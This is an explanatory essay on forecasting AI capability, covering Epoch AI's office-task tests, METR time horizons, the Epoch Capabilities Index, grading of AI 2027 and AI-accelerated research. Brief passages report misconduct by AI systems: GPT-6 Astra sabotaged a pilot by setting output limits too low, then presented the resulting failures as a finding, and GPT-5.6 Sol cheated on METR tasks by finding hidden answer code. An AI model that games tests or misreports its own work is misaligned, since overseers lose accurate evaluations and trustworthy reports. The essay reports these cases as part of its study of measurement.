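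Epoch AI came closer to testing models on a job when it gave them its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models.

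Newer models did better, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Even a perfect forecast of that index would have missed the 17-point difference in their work scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

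An average of 82% can still mean that nothing is good enough to use without changes. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, it meets all ten 14% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Epoch also removes tasks from the test as models master them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A result of no tasks passed therefore slightly understates what AI can do at Epoch.

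Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, tested Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, defined as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. The definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Even by this narrower definition, Mollick found areas where the model was still well behind people.

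### More impressive than useful?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict" (those who expect human-level AI soon), but more useful only at the slower rate that people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey results largely support this claim, with revenue as a possible exception.

The first half is hard to test because the two camps in the 2025 survey predicted benchmark scores about equally well. In mathematics, AI progressed faster than even people who had argued for short timelines, such as Todd, had expected.

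Whether the second half of the saying is true depends on what counts as useful. As a tool that people pay for and supervise, AI has spread faster than either camp expected, judging by revenue, which passed even the figure in *AI 2027*. The saying fits unsupervised work much better. Driverless taxis, AI in radiology and the first Remote Labor Index results lagged well behind impressive demonstrations, and AI's effects on GDP and employment have been as small as the more cautious forecasters expected.

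Even for unsupervised work, the saying may be true only temporarily. As long as someone has to find and correct a model's mistakes, an employer saves only part of the labour. Once the output is reliably good enough, the employer can hand over the whole task, as Epoch is starting to do with its charts. If many tasks are now close to that point, usefulness could grow faster than test scores for a time.

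## Measuring general capability so that it can be extrapolated

The early forecasters of human-level AI had no equivalent of a chess rating, but researchers now have several candidates. They can predict a language model's training loss from the computing power used to train it, measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, or combine its scores on many benchmarks into one number. Forecasts on these scales have mostly missed by months, while older forecasts of general capability missed by decades, but the newer forecasts also had much shorter lead times. It is still unclear how high a system must score before it can take over a job.

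### Predicting loss from computing power

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gives the correct word a probability of *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as *p* shrinks. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that average loss falls along a smooth curve, or scaling law, as developers use more compute, which is the total amount of calculation in training:

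$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Such curves are regular enough that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

The relationship between loss and particular skills is much less regular. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on some programming problems, but acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing data on how task scores change as models scale up, and found that the scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases.

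Training compute has also become a poorer guide because developers improve models in other ways. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Yet the length of software task that the best models could complete half the time grew from under two hours in April 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have missed most of that growth.

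### The length of task an AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures skills directly. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure using three sets of software and research tasks. These take a person between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

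METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has only an estimate. It then runs each AI system six times per task and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the 50% time horizon and *t* the length of a task, the curve has the form

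$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula in another form, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points give a *k* of about 0.81. The curve implies a 26% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours, and 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed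 on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | METR result published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The values come from different versions of the task set, so they are only roughly comparable. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year.

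Estimates of long horizons are much less certain than estimates of short ones. By early 2026 the newest models failed few of the tasks, and with so few failures the data barely constrain the point where the curve crosses 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

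Models can also cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs with cheating, so a forecaster could predict the model's skill correctly and still get the published horizon wrong.

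An AI with a time horizon of eight hours cannot necessarily do a day of someone's job, because METR's tasks, like other benchmark tasks, are self-contained and easy to check. METR also likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who does not yet know the project. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

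*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The trend in hours describes work with checkable answers, so it may be a poor guide to when AI can choose a research direction.

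### Slope and endpoint

If the doubling time *D* stays constant, the wait until the horizon grows from *h₀* to *h₁* is

$$T = D \times \log_2\frac{h_1}{h_0}$$

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and a forecaster thinks that AI will automate some kind of work when the horizon reaches 167 hours, a working month. That takes 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). The wait is 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 30 months if each takes four.

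Suppose the work instead requires three times the horizon, about 500 hours. That adds 1.6 doublings, which take 11 months at the slower rate and six at the faster one. In this example, a threefold error in the required horizon changes the forecast much less than the choice between two doubling times that both had support in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

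Errors in the human timings have little effect on the slope if they are similar across tasks. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by varying the timings. A systematic error as large as the differences between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by about five months at the faster rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope.

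Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the growth rate while models were crossing the two-to-30-minute range would have overestimated later growth. This can't explain the rapid growth of 2026, when the best models were already far above 30 minutes.

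The formula also assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. If each one takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the horizon reaches a working month after about 22 months instead of 30. All the doublings together would take no more than 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length by then. Forecasters who accept the same data can therefore differ by years if they disagree about whether doublings will speed up.

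A bigger difficulty is that nobody has established which horizon corresponds to automating a job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon necessarily does. Automating a job may require an ability the tasks do not measure, such as noticing that a project is no longer worth doing, and a longer horizon would not necessarily supply it. Setting the endpoint three times too low has little effect on the forecast date, but extrapolating the horizon cannot show when a job will be automated if that depends on an ability the horizon does not measure.

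### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark by linking easy and hard ones. Epoch AI gives each model one ability value, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing the set that best fits models' actual scores. Suppose two benchmarks have a steepness of 0.1 and difficulties of 130 and 160. A model with an ability of 145 should score 82% on the easier benchmark and 18% on the harder one. A model with an ability of 160 should score 95% and 50%. A model at 170 should score only slightly higher than that on the easier benchmark, but much higher on the harder one. As long as some models have been tested on both, the index can compare an old model tested only on the easier benchmark with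 a new one tested only on the harder benchmark.

Each extra ECI point adds the same amount to the log-odds on any one benchmark, so forecasters who extrapolate the index avoid Todd's mistake with low percentages. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about eight points a year until 2024 and has risen by about 14 a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. A five-point gain takes about four months at the average rate since September 2024.

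The ECI's unit is arbitrary, like an Elo point, and its scale can shift. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below the figure in the November brief, presumably because Epoch AI re-estimated the scale with more data. A forecast of "168 by November" could therefore have been right or wrong depending on which version was used to judge it. People who write forecasting questions about the ECI should specify whether later revisions count.

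A single overall score also leaves out differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on a software engineering version. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score, 164, but scored higher in software engineering, at 167. The best model overall was not the best at the skill most relevant to automating AI companies' own work. The index also covers only what benchmarks test, and models that roughly tied on it performed very differently on Epoch AI's own office tasks.

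### Forecasts measured in hours and months

When forecasts measure general capability in a unit, people can see how wrong they are before the final date. According to Todd, most forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It reached three hours in April, about eight months early.

GPT-5's time horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. The forecast of three hours by the end of 2026 required 2.8 doublings from there, or one about every six months. The horizon actually doubled about every three months until it reached three hours. Todd forecast six hours by the same date, which implies a doubling time of a little over four months, and thought in October that this was on track. The two forecasts differ mostly on whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Some of the observed speed may also come from METR's January 2026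 revision of its task set, which raised its estimate of the growth rate.

In mid-January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record time horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast the record for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because growth seemed to have sped up, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by November GPT-6 Astra was at about a working week, which taken literally is 40 hours. That is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's median, or three months of progress at recent rates, which is a small error compared with those in forecasts about famous mathematical problems.

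Forecasters have also overestimated progress on this scale. ryan_greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly convincing, and thought such progress might mean a 50% horizon of eight hours by August of that year. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might progress through the end of 2027. It is unusually easy to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. For each measure, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, divided the actual pace of change by the predicted pace, so 100% means on schedule. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they thought it was closer to 75%.

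| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from a start of 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon, against the model's central path | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

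The overall figure depends on how one averages such different measures. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures. There is no reason to think that a company's valuation and its models' skill at fixing software should count equally towards the arrival of human-level AI, so neither average is a speed in the way that 200 rating points per ply was.

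The two rows for the time horizon show how much a grade can depend on exactly how a forecast is presented. The graph published with the scenario mistakenly showed a faster rise than the underlying model's central path. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the scenario, because the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. But the horizon was slightly ahead of the path the forecasters had meant to draw.

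Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the grade to adjust the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work) during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen after 28 to 43 months, between August 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so in February they made the 65% estimate later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. All these dates assume that progress on the measures in the table leads to superintelligence in the order the scenario describes, which the grading cannot test.

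### A year of revised dates

The AI Futures Project also forecasts with a mathematical model, which it has revised several times. The version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone will have to judge when a company would have chosen the layoffs.

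| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the change in April. METR's revised task set and new models showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three working years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

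A rough calculation separates the effects of those two changes. Going from a one-hour horizon at 80% success to three working years (about 6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 50 months at four. Lowering the requirement to one working year saves another six months. The faster measured doubling time therefore accounts for about three quarters of the reduction, and the changed judgement about the endpoint accounts for the rest. The group's own model is more complicated and its median moved by only about a year and a half, but the example shows why new data could move the date so far.

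The endpoint still bothered the forecasters, so in August Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

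Uplift is closer to what matters than task length in hours, and using it makes the endpoint easier to agree on. But the starting point is uncertain, because nobody can measure uplift well. METR's trials with programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which probably understates the benefit, while employees surveyed at Anthropic estimated 4 on average. With the other numbers unchanged, the forecast is spring 2029 if present uplift is 1.2 and autumn 2027 if it is 4.

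Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that forecasts from time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, but their individual ranges were very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked, because all three methods fed into the same model of how much AI would speed up research, and an unexpected development affected that model within three months.

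### When AI changes its own trend

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

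In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took these estimates to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Arithmetic gives about the same figure, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is 0.72. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92.

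The new estimate also put the AI-driven research speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, this had been one of the measures on which reality was behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level. The scenario therefore went from too fast to too slow on this measure within nine months, although much of the change came from better evidence about the present.

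Lifland and colleagues considered both different settings for the existing model and changes to its structure, but they have only a preliminary account of what went wrong. The first explanation they list involves nearly fully automated coding. Their calculations also suggest that each extra ECI point has recently added more to research speed than earlier points did. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise leaves open whether the cause is more help with coding, better performance at research itself or something else. The cause matters for the next forecast because help with coding can't increase once AI does all of it, while better research judgement could keep raising research speed.

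They also kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The remaining simulations had a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. Requiring the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well moved the date later, because the first filter had favoured unusually rapid growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These deserve more weight than February 2027, which comes from the small share of simulations that matched a speed-up the model had mostly failed to predict.

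All the forecasters in the group now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. One new estimate of the slope moved their dates more than months of small corrections to the endpoint had.

That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the data, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. If AI's share is still 80%, the AI-driven speed-up is then only about 1.3. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR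 found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

The acceleration may also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that growth was fast because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. ECI growth had nearly doubled in 2024, before AI helped researchers much, so faster growth alone does not show that AI is improving AI. METR accepts that other causes probably contributed in late 2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

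If AI does cause most of the acceleration, the past slope is a poor guide to future progress, even when forecasters have measured it well. Better models do more research, which produces better models sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson points out that the outcome depends on whether this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute, since each further improvement may be harder to find.

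The next few records should help to distinguish these cases. Growth of 14 points a year would take the best ECI score from 174 in November 2026 to about 181 by May 2027. Growth 1.9 times as fast would take it to about 187, and compounding growth would take it higher. One new model recently added five points, almost as much as the gap between the first two forecasts, so a single release will not be enough to distinguish the cases.

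## Which features made a target forecastable

Forecasts of milestones have mostly missed by fewer years than forecasts of general capability. Part of that difference would exist even if people were equally good at forecasting both, because milestones tend to be closer and their outcomes become known sooner. Relative to lead time, many milestone forecasts were about as inaccurate as Simon's forecast about human work. No single feature reliably made a target forecastable. A short lead time and a series of past measurements helped most, as long as nobody found a new method or greatly increased the effort before the deadline.

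### How much of the difference is an artefact

People usually write forecast questions about milestones that look reachable, and rarely about achievements nobody is working towards. By contrast, people have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, however far away it was. A list of milestones will therefore contain more events that happen soon, even if forecasters have no special skill at predicting dates.

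Collections of famous predictions have a different bias, because bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and counted only one as correct, a gold medal for AI at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures were about radiologists, AI writing 90% of code, AI agents joining the workforce, and AI smarter than any human. That is a success rate of 20%, but six forecasts were still open, three of them listed as on track, so the final rate could be anywhere from 9% to 64%.

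To separate the effects of lead time and unresolved forecasts, suppose someone makes six forecasts in 2016, three about milestones and three about general capability.

| Invented forecast | Expected date | Actual date | Outcome known by the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | 2020 | 2018 | Yes |
| Milestone B | 2020 | 2020 | Yes |
| Milestone C | 2020 | 2024 | Yes |
| General capability D | 2036 | 2026 | Yes |
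| General capability E | 2036 | 2036 | No |
| General capability F | 2036 | 2056 | No |

In each group, one event takes half as long as expected, one takes exactly as long and one takes twice as long, so the forecaster is equally good at both kinds of forecast. But at the end of 2026, the milestone forecasts have an average error of two years, and the only resolved forecast of general capability has an error of ten. The second error is five times larger entirely because the general capability forecasts had a lead time of 20 years and the milestone forecasts had a lead time of four.

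Judging by the resolved forecasts also gets the direction of the error wrong. D happened ten years earlier than expected, so the forecaster looks too cautious about general capability. But once E and F have also happened, the three expected dates are more than three years too early on average. By contrast, counting expired deadlines as failures makes forecasters look too optimistic, as with the early forecasts of human-level AI.

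The 2016 survey forecast about theorems for top mathematics journals illustrates the lead-time effect. The task was specific, but the 50-year lead time left room for an error of about 40 years, nearly as large as the error so far in Simon's forecast about human work.

### Eleven forecasts compared

For 11 forecasts, the table gives the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, so a ratio of 4 means the event took four times as long as forecast. Using a ratio removes most of the effect of lead time. The table also lists six features that might have made the targets easier to forecast. "Developers optimising" means that skilled teams were already working hard on the target.

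| Forecast | Measured series | Agreed endpoint | Checkable answers | Developers optimising | Lead time of two years or less | Little dependence on adoption or politics | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | 4 |
| Simon, 1960: any human work | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Over 3 |
| Kurzweil, 1990: chess champion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
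| Hsu's team, 1990: chess champion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 3.5 |
| Coulom, 2014: Go without a handicap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Hinton, 2016: radiology | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Over 2 |
| AlQuraishi, 2018: protein shapes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Hypermind, 2021: about 50% on MATH | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | 0.2 |
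| AI researchers, 2024: famous open problem | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Under 0.1 |
| AI Digest, 2024–25: FrontierMath score | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 1 |
| Expert panel, 2025: three-hour time horizon at 80% success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | About 0.5 |

Several of the entries are judgement calls, and 11 well-known cases are not a fair sample. But the ratios for milestones range from under 0.1 to 4, so being specific did not keep the proportional errors small. The same miss in years gives a larger ratio when the forecast was short. Hsu's team missed by five years and Simon and Newell by 30, yet their ratios are nearly the same. Someone who has to prepare for the event will care more about how many years the forecast was off.

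A measured series made the clearest difference in chess, where Kurzweil had ratings and Simon did not. It helped less in Go and protein folding, because new methods and a rich company changed the rate of progress. The series also has to measure the right thing. Cotra built a model to estimate when people could afford enough computing power to train an AI that would transform the world. In a later review, quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, Alexander found that the model's figures for spending and the price of computing were close. But Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, those rates produce gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold. The 30% came mostly from one study of a single image-recognition task.

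An agreed endpoint makes forecast errors easier to see but does not make them smaller. The researchers' forecast for a Millennium problem has the most extreme ratio in the table, even though the problem has an exact mathematical endpoint. Careful criteria can also leave room for judgement. One item in *Hurtling through 2026* required AI to match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or another game of similar difficulty, without extra training for it. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, but whoever scored the item had to guess how long a child would take. Agreed endpoints do make forecasts easier to compare, since they prevent disagreements like the 69-year gap between the 2023 survey's dates for HLMI and full automation.

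Whether answers could be checked affected the direction of forecast errors more than their size. In mathematics, Go and protein folding, AI mostly reached milestones before the forecast date, partly because developers can train and test a system quickly when a computer can score the result. In radiology and driving, where mistakes are rare or hard to judge, it reached them later than forecast. Chess is an exception, because most early forecasts were too optimistic even though every game has a clear result. Scores on altered images and on SWE-Bench Verified also fell short of forecasts, although a program could check every answer.

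Heavy optimisation by developers can make a target easier to forecast if the effort is steady. The largest surprises came when effort changed, as when DeepMind entered Go and protein folding or when Google trained Minerva on mathematical text. Steady effort did not guarantee an accurate forecast, since forecasters overestimated the 2025 score on SWE-Bench Verified while AI companies were training hard for it. Optimisation can also make a target less useful, because a forecaster may predict the score correctly without learning much about the underlying ability. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that researchers have found test questions from many of them in training data.

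A short lead time limits how many new methods and investments can arrive before the deadline, but it makes forecasting easy only if conditions stay similar over that period. It helped on FrontierMath. However, Hypermind's forecasters missed the June 2022 score on MATH less than a year ahead, and Amodei's forecast about AI writing code failed with a lead time of only three to six months.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

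Comparing forecasts by different people mixes the effect of lead time with differences in skill. Using a single document that covers several years partly avoids this problem. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about AI from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, described a plausible 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year.

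*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scored 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions, covering the first three years, and found 19 fully right, nine partly right and seven wrong. The share that was fully right fell with distance, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year builds on the one before. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so small differences mean little. Kokotajlo's predictions averaged 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2. Isaac Asimov's had averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but he was looking 36 years ahead on average.

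Kokotajlo's essay also tests whether politics is harder to forecast than technology. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that its technical claims held up while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to begin writing notes to themselves, as reasoning models now do, and then to become agents that work in groups. He also expected AI revenue in 2023 to be high enough to pay back training runs costing over $100 million. He predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps with their own technology, but neither happened as he described. Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*, whose technical forecasts are roughly on track. It forecast that China would centralise its AI labs and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

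Nardo's division has exceptions. Kokotajlo got revenue right, though it is an economic outcome. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he foresaw US restrictions on chip exports to China, a political decision, but put them in mid-2024 instead of late 2022. It also notes that AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than the essay predicted. Kokotajlo acknowledged two other technical errors in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected new chip factories to open sooner, and he had thought that agents would come from training language models on games, but companies trained the models on mathematics, programming and web research instead.

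Some of the political predictions were also more detailed. A story in which religious groups build their own internet required several things to happen, so it was less likely to come true than any one of them. The outcomes were harder to measure too. Kokotajlo told Collier he couldn't tell whether AI propaganda was negligible or as extensive as he had predicted, because bot farm operators do not publish their data.

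Even so, Nardo seems right that the technical and political forecasts differed in an important way. Kokotajlo made the technical forecasts by asking what the obvious next step would be and by extrapolating the growth in model size. He tried something similar in politics, expecting technology companies to keep favouring the left in their moderation and conservatives to build alternatives. Then the companies favoured the left less, and some of them began to support Donald Trump. A few people can reverse a political trend in a year, while a trend in computing power depends on factories and investments that take years to put in place.

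A weaker second test is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027 and an arms race between the United States and China. *How did Leo do?* (2026) reviewed the essay's claims, relying largely on Claude to check them. One reader of the review thought Aschenbrenner's essay had held up well for its age, except perhaps on the race with China.

Economic forecasts fit Nardo's pattern less well. Kokotajlo, like most of the forecasters in Todd's review, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP by 2026, but forecasts of little change are usually safe. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue, which grew quickly. Outcomes that depended on adoption were therefore harder to predict, but they did not always come late.

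Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* gives wider ranges than the 2021 essay, although it looks less far ahead and took a team months to prepare. Nardo attributes the wider ranges to the growing importance of politics. Kokotajlo's interview suggests they are also wider because *AI 2027* covers more technological change in fewer years, including AI that automates its own development. When progress is speeding up, the number of years ahead understates how difficult a forecast is.

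### Where experts can learn to forecast

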